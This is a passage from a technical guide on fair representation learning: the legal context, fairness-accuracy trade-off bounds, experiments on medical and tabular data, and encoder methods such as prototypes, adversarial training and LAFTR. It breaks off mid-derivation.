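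Under the Justice Department's opinion, plaintiffs would also have to identify an alternative that is equally effective for the employer and produces less unequal outcomes. If courts adopt that view, the accuracy lost in debiasing will matter legally. A debiased model that predicts as well as the original would be such an alternative, but an employer could more easily dismiss one that predicts worse.

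The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Ceccon and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how to do this in practice or what evidence of effort is enough. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

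No US or EU law defines a fair representation. Title VII applies to employment practices and their outcomes, and the AI Act's duty on bias applies to datasets. A company that has removed all information about sex from an embedding still has to show that its hiring decisions are lawful.

### The case against changing the representation

An organization can try to meet its chosen fairness standard by changing the data, changing how the model learns, or adjusting the predictions afterwards. Removing group information from a representation is popular, but Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that it is often the wrong choice when accuracy is the priority, as in medical diagnosis.

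Their argument is easiest to follow for a model that diagnoses skin lesions. Each photograph contains features of the lesion, which the disease causes, and features such as skin color, which depend on the patient's group. Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if skin color adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion features are known:

P(Y | lesion, skin color) = P(Y | lesion)

This equality can fail when groups differ in base rates, in labeling or in how the disease looks. "Biased" is therefore a technical term here that covers real differences as well as errors.

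1. Ordinary training uses whatever helps to predict the label and ignores everything else, so it encodes skin color only if the training data are biased.
2. Removing group information changes the model only if the model would otherwise have encoded some, so it has an effect only if the training data are biased.
3. A representation without group information can use only the lesion features. It loses nothing relevant to the label only if skin color adds nothing in the test data, which means that the test data must be unbiased.
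4. If the test data have the same distribution as the training data, they can't be unbiased while the training data are biased. Removing group information therefore can't both change the model and leave its performance intact.

Researchers usually create a test set by splitting one dataset at random, which is the situation in step 4. Jones and colleagues cite four earlier comparisons on such splits in which fair representations did not consistently improve on ordinary training.

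Step 1 is an idealization. A model with too little data may pick up skin color by accident, and removing it could then help, although Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets. They also define performance as the information the representation carries about the label. Losing some of that information does not always change a yes-or-no decision, so accuracy can stay the same. Determining how large the loss will be requires a separate theorem on base rates.

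### What 660 training runs found

The argument leaves open whether removing group information helps when the training data are biased and the model will be used on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues tested this on five medical image datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of photographs of the back of the eye. The sensitive attributes were sex, age, race and skin type, which gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They made four versions of each combination and trained three kinds of model five times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

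The researchers used four versions of the data. One was the original, which they treated as unbiased. In the other three, they altered the data for half of the sick patients in one group. They blurred the images in one version (a difference in how the disease looks), deleted the patients in another (a difference in base rates) and relabeled them as healthy in the third (label bias). They compared ordinary training with two methods that hide the group from the representation. One hides it overall, and the other hides it separately among sick and healthy patients, which corresponds to equalized odds. Both methods showed the same pattern.

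When the researchers trained and tested on the original data, hiding the group lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations. When they trained on biased data and tested on the original data, hiding the group clearly helped only if they had blurred one group's images and the group was easy to recognize, in which case the model became more accurate for the blurred group. Hiding the group brought little benefit when they had deleted or relabeled patients.

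The result for deleted patients makes sense. If sick people are rarer in one group, signs of disease help predict group membership, so an encoder that removes information about the group must also remove some information about disease. The result for relabeled patients is more surprising, because wrong labels usually do less damage when a model can't distinguish the groups.

When a classifier could easily recognize group membership, hiding it tended to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group without harming the other. When recognition was hard, both groups lost substantial accuracy. Jones and colleagues suggest that a strong group signal is easier to remove without affecting the features of the disease, while a weak one may be mixed up with them.

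This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. Jones and Glocker measured an AUC above 0.9 for every attribute in the chest X-rays and below 0.9 for every attribute in the skin and eye images, so the type of image, the size of the dataset or the disease itself could account for part of the pattern. The biases were also artificial, and real datasets usually have several at once.

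### Levelling down

A model can reach equality by serving one group worse without serving another better, which researchers call levelling down. In the example of the 200 applicants, the true-positive rate is 80% for group A and 60% for group B. Rejecting another eight qualified people from group A lowers its rate to 60% and satisfies equal opportunity, but nobody in group B benefits. In a model that detects disease, the same change would mean missing the illness in eight more patients.

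Matsui Smola and Smola show how easily this happens. They took ten random splits of each of three datasets and looked for the most informative rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly, measuring information by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In all 30 cases, the best such rule was exactly as informative as the best rule for the group that is harder to predict. Exact equality therefore made predictions for that group neither more nor less informative than a cutoff chosen for it alone. The only information lost was about the group that is easier to predict.

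Whether this is acceptable depends on what the model allocates. An employer with 50 jobs who hires fewer people from group A can hire more from group B, but a missed diagnosis in one group doesn't help anyone in the other. Many researchers in medicine have therefore dropped equality as the goal and aim to make the model as accurate as possible for every group, or for whichever group it serves worst. Better measurements or labels for that group can raise the model's accuracy for it, which no equality constraint does by itself.

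### When the representation is the right place

Jones and colleagues make their argument about tasks where performance is the goal. They note that researchers first developed fair representations to equalize acceptance rates. An organization that wants equal rates for their own sake has already accepted some loss of measured accuracy, and if it distrusts the labels, it may not consider a lower score on them a loss.

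A party that releases a representation has a different reason to change it, which is that it can't adjust the predictions of classifiers other people will build later. A fully group-blind representation guarantees demographic parity for all of those classifiers. No releasing party can guarantee equalized odds for all of them, because equalized odds depends on each task's labels. Matsui Smola and Smola cite a proof that no features allowing accurate predictions are fair for every task.

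Hiring law is another reason to change the representation rather than set separate cutoffs for each group. Separate cutoffs require the employer to use group membership when making decisions, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. An encoder needs group labels only during training, but it may still be legally risky, since the Justice Department's objection to race-conscious hiring could extend to a model that an employer trained to equalize selection rates by race.

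### A decision procedure

1. Establish who will use the representation. If other people will build their own models on it, change the representation, aim for independence and use probes to check for leakage.
2. If one organization makes all the decisions, examine the labels. Where they are reliable, use equal opportunity or equalized odds. Where they are biased against a group, correct them if possible, and don't rely on error rates that use them. Choose demographic parity if equal acceptance is the goal or if there is good reason to think that the base-rate gap is an artifact.
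3. Consider whether the bias will still be there when the model is in use. If it will, hiding the group is unlikely to improve accuracy, and adjusting the predictions is usually simpler where the law allows it. If it won't, hiding the group is most promising when the disease or other condition looks different in the training images of one group and a classifier can recognize the group with an AUC above about 0.9.
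4. Train an ordinary model as well, and compare the two on data that resemble the intended use. To test a repair that should work on unbiased data, collect a set of carefully checked cases, which can be much smaller than a training set.
5. Compare true-positive rates, false-positive rates and accuracy for each group separately. If the gap closed only because one group did worse, reject the repair unless the places that group lost went to someone else.

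## Estimating in advance how much accuracy fairness will cost

If the standard is demographic parity, a team can calculate a minimum error rate from the groups' base rates alone, before training a model. Predicting how much accuracy a particular model will lose takes more work. If the labels are biased, part of the measured loss may come from errors in the labels rather than worse predictions.

### A limit from the base rates

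Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any model and any two groups

error rate in group a + error rate in group b ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

The proof has three steps. In it, p is a group's base rate, q is the share of the group that the model accepts, and e is the model's error rate on that group.

1. Suppose 40 of a group's 100 members have a positive label and the model accepts only 30 people. It must have rejected at least 10 people with a positive label, and each of those is an error. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its acceptance rate, |p − q|.
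2. One can get from p_a to p_b directly, or by way of q_a and q_b. The detour can't be shorter, so |p_a − p_b| ≤ |p_a − q_a| + |q_a − q_b| + |q_b − p_b|.
3. The middle term is the parity gap, and by step 1 the other two are at most e_a and e_b. Subtracting the parity gap from both sides gives the result.

The limit can't be improved without more information about the data. Among the 200 applicants, the rule that accepted 30 people from each group misclassified 10% of each. Those error rates add up to 20 percentage points, which is exactly the base-rate gap.

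In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 67.3% of the people are men, and 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the positive label, a high income. Full parity therefore forces the error rates for men and women to sum to at least 19.7 points. The overall error is lowest if all the errors fall on women, the smaller group. A model could accept exactly the men with high incomes and 31.0% of women, including all those with high incomes. It would then be wrong about no men and 19.7% of women, for an overall error of 0.327 × 19.7 = 6.4%. Lowering the men's acceptance rate to 11.3% instead would give an overall error of 13.3%.

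So no model can satisfy full parity on Adult and be more than 93.6% accurate. If the base rates were equal, this bound would not rule out perfect accuracy. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarizes a consistent result by Menon and Williamson, that a model can reach maximum accuracy and fairness together only if the label is independent of the sensitive attribute.

### Why the limit is not the cost

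The 6.4% is a minimum for the total error, not an estimate of the accuracy that a project will lose. Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary network on Adult, then four more networks with increasing pressure to hide sex from a second network that tried to guess it. The last column of the table shows their theorem applied to each result. All figures except the weights are percentages or percentage points.

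| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

At a weight of 5, the parity gap fell by almost 16 points and overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. The ordinary network already made far more errors than the theorem requires, so debiasing could change which people it got wrong without adding many errors. This would not be possible with a model that was nearly perfect to begin with.

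In the last row, raising the weight from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The theorem accounts for almost none of that drop, so someone who saw only this row would badly overestimate how much accuracy must be given up for parity on Adult.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best decision rule is similar in both groups and the labels are not too noisy, making the groups' representations more alike limits the difference between their error rates. On Adult this didn't help much. The difference was 11.5 points with ordinary training and between 10.6 and 11.6 points in the other four networks.

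A party that releases a representation can use another version of the theorem, which replaces the parity gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. No classifier that uses only the representation can have a parity gap larger than this distance. If the distance is 0.05 and a task has a base-rate gap of 20 points, every such classifier's error rates on the two groups sum to at least 15 points. The releasing party can calculate this bound for the tasks it expects, and may decide to hide less information about group membership.

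### When the limit is empty

When the parity gap is larger than the base-rate gap, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative. Error rates are never negative, so the theorem then places no restriction on them. The original model for the 200 applicants is an example, with a limit of 20 − 21 = −1.

This happens whenever a model exaggerates a difference in its labels. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which CelebA photographs carry the label "attractive". The base-rate gap between women and men is 40 points, but ordinary training gave a parity gap of 52.8. An adversarial method reduced the parity gap to 45.9, while average precision went from 84.5% to 84.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. Removing the excess above 40 points need not reduce accuracy, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

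Reducing the parity gap below 40 points makes some errors unavoidable. The researchers' own method, FairSplit, confines information about sex to a part of the embedding that the classifier doesn't use. It reduced the gap to 18.3 points, a level at which the error rates must sum to at least 21.7 points, and average precision fell to 80.4%.

### Changing only the base-rate gap

Datasets differ in many ways besides the base-rate gap, so Shkabrii and colleagues measured the gap's effect by varying it within a single task, which was to predict from CelebA photographs whether a person is smiling. They resampled the four combinations of sex and label to produce gaps of 5 to 45 points. They kept the number of photographs, the share of women, the overall share of smiling people and all training settings the same. The table gives averages over five runs.

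| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Average precision, ordinary training | Average precision, FairSplit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 6.7 |

The accuracy loss rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points. These figures probably understate the effect, because with fixed settings the remaining parity gap also grew, from 0.7 to 20.3 points. Shrinking the gap to the same small size in every model would have reduced accuracy further in the last rows.

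Much of the increase in lost precision occurs because there is more unfairness to remove. FairSplit removed 3.3 points of parity gap in the first row and 25.4 in the last, losing about 0.27 and 0.26 points of average precision per point removed. In the rows between, the loss was 0.14 to 0.22 per point. As a rough guide for this task, removing four to seven points of parity gap lowered average precision by one point. The experiment covers one task and one method, and its ordinary model was almost perfect, so this rate may not apply to a project with a weaker model.

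### Estimating the best reachable curve

The limit from the base rates doesn't depend on the inputs. A model could reach it only if the inputs determined everyone's label, and nobody can predict income perfectly from census records. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) therefore distinguishes two trade-off curves.

The label-space curve shows the best accuracy at each level of fairness for a hypothetical model that is given the label and the sensitive attribute. No real model can exceed this accuracy at the same level of fairness. The data-space curve shows the best accuracy for a model that uses only the actual inputs, such as photographs. Getting a result between the two curves requires better or additional data.

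With two groups, a yes-or-no label and demographic parity, the label-space curve takes only arithmetic:

minimum overall error = share of the smaller group × (base-rate gap − parity gap)

For the Adult dataset, this gives a maximum accuracy of 93.6% with no parity gap, 95.2% with a gap of 5 points, and 100% with a gap of 19.7 points.

The data-space curve requires training. Dehdashtian and colleagues built an estimator called U-FaTE, which looks for an encoder f that minimizes

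(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × dependence between f(X) and S

Here X is the input and λ sets the priority given to fairness. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as λ approaches 1 only fairness counts. For equalized odds, U-FaTE measures the dependence separately among people with the same label. It then works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each input into a set of features.
2. A second stage maps the features to the representation. In place of the prediction loss, it uses a measure of how strongly the representation depends on the target label. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution for the given features.
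3. For each batch of training data, U-FaTE solves the second stage with the network fixed, then adjusts the network with the second stage fixed.
4. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the finished representation, which gives one pair of accuracy and fairness figures.
5. Repeating all this for other values of λ gives the rest of the curve.

For the label-space curve, U-FaTE also receives the label and the sensitive attribute as inputs.

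On CelebA, the researchers predicted whether a person has high cheekbones, with four groups defined by sex and age. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve was nearly flat at 100%, because a perfect model satisfies both. The data-space curve was lower by about 20 points where the fairness requirement was loose and 40 points where it was strict. In this task, the accuracy loss comes from how little information the photographs contain about the label, so better inputs could reduce it.

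By contrast, the researchers found no trade-off on FairFace, a set of face photographs with a balanced mix of races, when the task was to predict sex and race was the sensitive attribute. U-FaTE's data-space estimate for demographic parity was 94.4% accuracy with a gap of 3.1 points, while three existing methods reached 91.4 to 93.3% with gaps of around 6 points. Those methods could therefore have improved on both measures.

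The estimated curves can be wrong in either direction. Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that U-FaTE may not find the best solution, so its curves are probably too low. They also fitted and evaluated the curves on the same data, which tends to make them too high. On FairFace, a few publicly available models beat the data-space curve, and the researchers suggest that these models had learned from additional data. But the models still made their predictions from the same photographs, so a true limit set by the photographs would have applied to them too. The data-space curve is therefore better treated as a demanding benchmark for a network of a given size trained on a given dataset.

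The data-space curve is still useful for planning. A team whose model is far below it should work on its training method, and a team whose model is already close to it should look for better inputs.

### The curve for equalized odds

Zhao and Gordon's theorem doesn't apply to equalized odds. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) uses mutual information to characterize the best trade-off curve for equalized odds. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are independent.

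utility = I(Ŷ; Y)

violation = I(Ŷ; S | Y)

The second quantity is the information that the prediction carries about a person's group among people with the same label. It is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds.

If every model must give a definite answer for each input, the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness can have jumps and dents. Choosing randomly between models smooths them out. Suppose one model is 85% accurate with an equalized odds gap of 20 points, and another is 81% accurate with a gap of 4 points. Tossing a coin to choose the model for each applicant gives an expected accuracy of 83% and a gap of at most 12 points. Xu proves that, when the trade-off is measured in mutual information, mixing at most two models is enough to come arbitrarily close to any point on the best curve, provided the outcome of the coin toss is disclosed.

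Each further reduction of the same size in the violation therefore lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. A project that can accept a small violation may avoid the part of the curve where utility falls fastest. Applicants might not accept a coin toss, but the result is useful even if nobody uses one, because a published curve that dips below the straight line between two of its own points can't be the best available.

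Xu also shows that equalized odds does not always reduce utility. It must do so when three conditions hold: the sensitive attribute improves the prediction, every label occurs in every group, and the other inputs reveal nothing about the group beyond what the label reveals. Under these conditions, a model that satisfies equalized odds exactly can do no better than the best model that ignores the sensitive attribute. One could estimate the loss by training one model with the attribute and another without it, then comparing their utility.

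The third condition rarely holds in raw data, where proxies are common, so Xu relies on earlier methods to transform the inputs so that they meet it. In Xu's experiments on Adult, as predicted, models exceeded the utility available without the sensitive attribute only when their violation was above zero.

### When the labels are the wrong yardstick

All the costs so far are measured against recorded labels. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) objects that researchers acknowledge label bias when designing fair models but overlook it when evaluating them. If a bank's records wrongly mark some good customers as bad risks, a model that corrects this will lose accuracy on a test set drawn from the same records.

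Wick and colleagues simulated datasets, added increasing amounts of bias and scored the models on both the biased and the unbiased versions. On unbiased test data, fairer models were also more accurate. *How to be fair?* (2024), which reanalyzes these results, notes that, as Wick and colleagues conceded, when the bias came from who was included in the data, all the fair methods failed except one that also learned from unlabeled examples. In the peer reviews NeurIPS published as *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers objected that this method assumes the unlabeled examples are fair and that every experiment used synthetic data.

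Later evidence partly answers the second objection. *ABCFair* (2024) tested several methods on SchoolPerformance, a dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label. The methods learned from the biased labels. Their accuracy on those labels fell as fairness rose, but their accuracy on the unbiased labels rose with fairness. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so relying on the usual trade-off curve can lead to choosing the wrong method. This is one dataset, though, and few others have both kinds of label.

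### An example in which fairness raises accuracy

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves when this can happen. In an example that fits the paper's assumptions, group A has 200 people and group B has 100. Half of each group have a strong file and half a weak one. In both groups, 80% of the people with strong files and 20% of those with weak files are qualified, but whoever recorded the outcomes marked half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified.

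| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files: truly qualified | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Strong files: recorded as qualified | 80 of 100 | 20 of 50 |
| Weak files: truly qualified | 20 of 100 | 10 of 50 |
| Weak files: recorded as qualified | 20 of 100 | 5 of 50 |

Ordinary training accepts the strong files in group A and rejects everyone in group B, because even among group B's strong files, most people have an unfavorable label. Accepting the strong files in both groups would satisfy an equal opportunity requirement measured on the same biased labels. The true-positive rate would be 80% in group A and also 80% in group B, where 20 of the 25 people recorded as qualified would be accepted.

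| | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.3% | 70% |
| With equal opportunity | 75% | 80% |

On the recorded labels, fairness appears to cost 3.3 points. In fact it raises accuracy by 10 points.

The constraint works because the recorder missed half of the qualified people with strong files and half of those with weak files. The share of recorded positives who have strong files is therefore still 80%, and the best rule passes the test. Rejecting all of group B would now require rejecting all of group A too, which would produce many errors on A's correct labels. This protection depends on group A being large enough: with these numbers, if group B made up more than three quarters of the data, rejecting everyone would produce the fewest recorded errors.

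Which fairness standard helps depends on how the bias arose. Equalized odds would exclude the best rule here, because qualified people mislabeled as unqualified count as false positives when the rule accepts them. The rule accepts 40% of those recorded as unqualified in group B, against 20% in group A. If the qualified people were missing from the data instead of mislabeled, the false-positive rates would match and equalized odds would allow the best rule. Demographic parity would then exclude it, because it would accept 40% of the people left in group B and 50% of group A. With mislabeled data, the best rule in this example satisfies parity, because changing labels doesn't change who is in the data and the rule accepts half of each group, although Blum and Stangl consider parity inadequate in this case too.

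The most important assumption is that the groups' true base rates are equal. Blum and Stangl admit that this may not be realistic everywhere, and give the example of alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ much more than offending does. Suppose instead that the labels are correct and only 20 of the 100 people in group B have strong files. Accepting only people with strong files would then accept 16 of the group's 32 qualified members, a true-positive rate of 50%. Requiring equal opportunity would exclude the best rule and lower accuracy on the true labels.

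*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution and any class of models. The extended theorem still requires some robustness, and it requires the most accurate model on unbiased data to be fair already, which nobody can check from the biased data alone. *How to be fair?* adds that minimizing a fairness measure doesn't always lead to the fairest possible distribution.

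### When the labels are right but the inputs are worse

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) considers data in which the labels are correct but the features describe one group less accurately. Suppose equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people take a test, and the qualified score 4 on average while the unqualified score 1. In group A the scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the best cutoff, 2.5, wrongly rejects 6.7% of qualified people. In group B the test is noisier, with a standard deviation of 2, and the same cutoff rejects 22.7% of them.

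To reject only 6.7% of group B's qualified members, the cutoff for B has to fall to 1. Half of its unqualified members then pass, and the group's error rate rises from 22.7% to 28.3%. Because the labels are correct, this is a real loss of accuracy. A better test for group B would avoid it. Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting more features makes qualified and unqualified people easier to tell apart.

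They measure this separability by Chernoff information, which indicates how low the best classifier's error rate can be. If this information is lower for one group, equal opportunity reduces accuracy on the data at hand. They also prove that for any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy, there are "ideal" distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against ideal data. But such distributions always exist, so they are not evidence that a particular dataset is biased. Anyone who wants to dismiss an accuracy loss as an artifact still has to show what is wrong with the labels or measurements.

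### Four public programs

The best field evidence that fairness can be cheap comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programs that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas, with race as the sensitive attribute
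- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California, comparing richer and poorer neighborhoods
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador, comparing students who were old for their grade with the rest
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their funding goal on the website DonorsChoose, comparing schools by poverty level

The first three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth was a simulation on public data. The researchers measured accuracy as precision, the share of those selected who turned out to need help. Their fairness standard was equal opportunity, which requires the program to reach the same share of those in need in every group. To meet it, they used past data to choose a separate cutoff for each group, then tested the cutoffs on later data.

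Ordinary models had large disparities. In the jail program, the true-positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students reached 250%. Separate cutoffs greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any program. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the tests could miss a modest loss in so few time periods, so the small size of the changes is stronger evidence.

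Fairness can lower precision very little when people on either side of the cutoff are about equally likely to need help. Suppose 50% of the people just above the cutoff in one group need help, as do 48% of those just below it in the other group. Moving 50 of the 500 places from the first group to the second means reaching one fewer person in need, which lowers precision by 0.2 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues also suggest that when places are scarce, people in need are common on both sides of the cutoff. They expect precision to fall more where programs have more places, or where the features predict need much better in one group than in another. In the jail program, the one where they report varying the number of places, precision stayed about the same.

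The finding should apply to other programs that ration help, use equal opportunity as their standard and can legally use group membership in each decision. It does not apply to demographic parity when base rates differ a lot, because Zhao and Gordon's limit then applies. The legal condition excludes US employment tests, and the calculation above doesn't fit medical diagnosis, which has no fixed number of places to allocate. Rodolfa and colleagues also adjusted the decisions of finished models without changing any representation, so an encoder that has to discard group information may lose more accuracy on the same data.

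## Training an encoder to leave out the sensitive attribute

To train an encoder that leaves out information about a person's group, nearly every method adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness loss

The prediction loss is the usual error on the target labels, and the fairness loss measures how strongly the representation depends on the sensitive attribute. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus λ times the fairness loss. Suppose one encoder has a prediction loss of 0.30 and a fairness loss of 0.20, while a fairer one has 0.35 and 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.320 and 0.355, so training favors the more accurate encoder. With λ = 1, they are 0.50 and 0.40, so training favors the fairer one. The two totals are equal at λ = 1/3, so if these are the only two options, changing λ affects the choice only when it crosses that value.

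A team can't tell from λ alone how fair a model will be, because each method measures its fairness loss in different units, so they have to train the model at several values and measure the results. Putting more weight on fairness also stops helping at some point. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, found that the parity gap on Adult fell roughly in a straight line as they shifted weight from prediction to fairness, and then leveled off. At the extreme, an encoder can reach a fairness loss of zero by giving everyone the same representation, which is useless for prediction.

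Some methods add a third term, the reconstruction loss, which measures how badly a separate network (the decoder) recovers the original input from the representation. This term leads the encoder to keep information that the current task doesn't need but a later one might. The methods differ mostly in how they measure the fairness loss.

### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by their similarity to K prototypes, which are invented people with the same features as the real ones. Person x's share of prototype k is

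M(x, k) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

where v_k is the prototype and d is a squared distance in which each feature has its own learned weight. A person might be 70% prototype 1, 20% prototype 2 and 10% prototype 3, and these three shares are the representation. The loss is

A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- L_z, the fairness loss, adds up over all prototypes the difference between the two groups' average shares.
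- L_x, the reconstruction loss, is the squared difference between a person's features and the average of the prototypes, weighted by the person's shares.
- L_y is the prediction loss. Each prototype has a learned score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted score is the average of these, again weighted by the shares.

L-BFGS, a standard optimizer, adjusts the prototypes, their scores and the feature weights together. Zemel and colleagues fixed the loss weight A_x at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two loss weights. On test data from Adult, the average shares of men and women differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype.

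If the average shares are equal, the average predicted scores are equal too, because a score is a weighted sum of shares, but acceptance rates can still differ. Suppose there are two prototypes and everyone in group A is half of each, while in group B half the people are 90% prototype 1 and the other half are 10% prototype 1. The average shares are 50% in both groups, so L_z is zero. But a rule that accepts anyone who is more than 60% prototype 1 accepts half of group B and nobody in group A. To guarantee equal acceptance rates under any rule, the encoder would have to draw one prototype at random for each person, according to their shares, and pass on only that prototype.

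The feature weights in d can differ between the groups. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities, one where good grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sports does. But the encoder then needs to know each applicant's group when it is in use, which may be a legal problem for the same reason that separate cutoffs are.

Training is also unreliable. Edwards and Storkey found that it often got stuck and depended heavily on the starting values, though they got good results after enough attempts. Prototypes are a poor fit for images because the decoder would have to rebuild every photograph as a blend of a few templates. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, object that the method loses too much information even on tabular data.

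### Adversarial training

Edwards and Storkey replaced the prototypes with a neural network, and the fixed fairness formula with an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. Their loss is

α × reconstruction loss + γ × prediction loss − β × adversary's loss

The minus sign means that the encoder's total falls when the adversary does badly. The adversary itself trains to do well. Training alternates between the two:

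1. Take a batch of people, compute their representations, and adjust the adversary to predict their groups better. The encoder stays fixed.
2. Take another batch and adjust the encoder, the decoder and the network that predicts the label. They should reduce the reconstruction and prediction losses and increase the adversary's loss. The adversary stays fixed.
3. Repeat until the time runs out.

The paper's pseudocode swaps the two sets of parameters in its update lines, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text instead.

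A gradient reversal layer makes it possible to update both the encoder and the adversary in one pass. It sits between them and leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it flips the sign of the gradient, which pushes the encoder toward representations that make the adversary's predictions worse.

Edwards and Storkey compared their adversarial method with Zemel's on Adult and on about 100,000 US hospital records. For the hospital records, the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was race. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data, and scored the models by accuracy minus t times the parity gap, for t from 0 to 3. The adversarial method scored higher at every t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on the hospital records.

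### Matching the adversary to the fairness standard

The adversary's usual loss has no direct connection to any standard of fairness. It also works poorly when one group is much larger than the other. In the Adult dataset, 67% of the people are men, so an adversary can reach 67% accuracy by always predicting "man", without using the representation.

LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues, fixes both problems by scoring the adversary on each group separately. For demographic parity the score is

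share of group A identified correctly + share of group B identified correctly − 1

An adversary that always gives the same answer scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 regardless of group sizes, and a perfect adversary scores 1.

This score also limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses the representation. In the 200-applicant example, the model accepts 38% of group A and 17% of group B. An adversary that predicts "group A" for everyone the model accepts and "group B" for everyone it rejects is right about 38% of group A and 83% of group B. Its score is 0.38 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.21, which equals the model's parity gap. Any classifier can be turned into an adversary this way, so no classifier's parity gap can exceed the best possible adversary's score. That score is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations.

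For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the target label, and LAFTR adds the adversary's score among people with Y = 1 to its score among people with Y = 0. The same model then scores 0.2375, the sum of its two error-rate gaps. For equal opportunity, LAFTR uses only one of the two labels. CFair, a variant described in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022), trains a separate adversary for each label.

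The choice of score makes a big difference. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) trained LAFTR separately for each standard and measured all three gaps, given here in percentage points.

| LAFTR trained for | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2.9 | 24.4 | 2.7 |
| Equalized odds | 12.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Equal opportunity | 9.8 | 15.4 | 2.2 |

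Madras and colleagues define the equal opportunity gap on people with Y = 0, so the small gap in the top row is a difference in false-positive rates. The equalized odds gap adds the gaps for both labels, so its other 21.7 points are a difference in true-positive rates. Hardt's definition of equal opportunity compares true-positive rates, and the encoder trained for parity fails it badly.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

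Ordinary training moves toward a fixed target. In adversarial training, each network's target moves whenever the other network changes.

A very small model shows what can go wrong. Let the representation be a single number, c for men and −c for women, and let the adversary multiply it by a weight w and predict "man" if the result is positive. Use c × w as a measure of how well the adversary does. The encoder's updates lower c × w and the adversary's updates raise it. If both move at once, with a step size of η, then

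new c = c − ηw

new w = w + ηc

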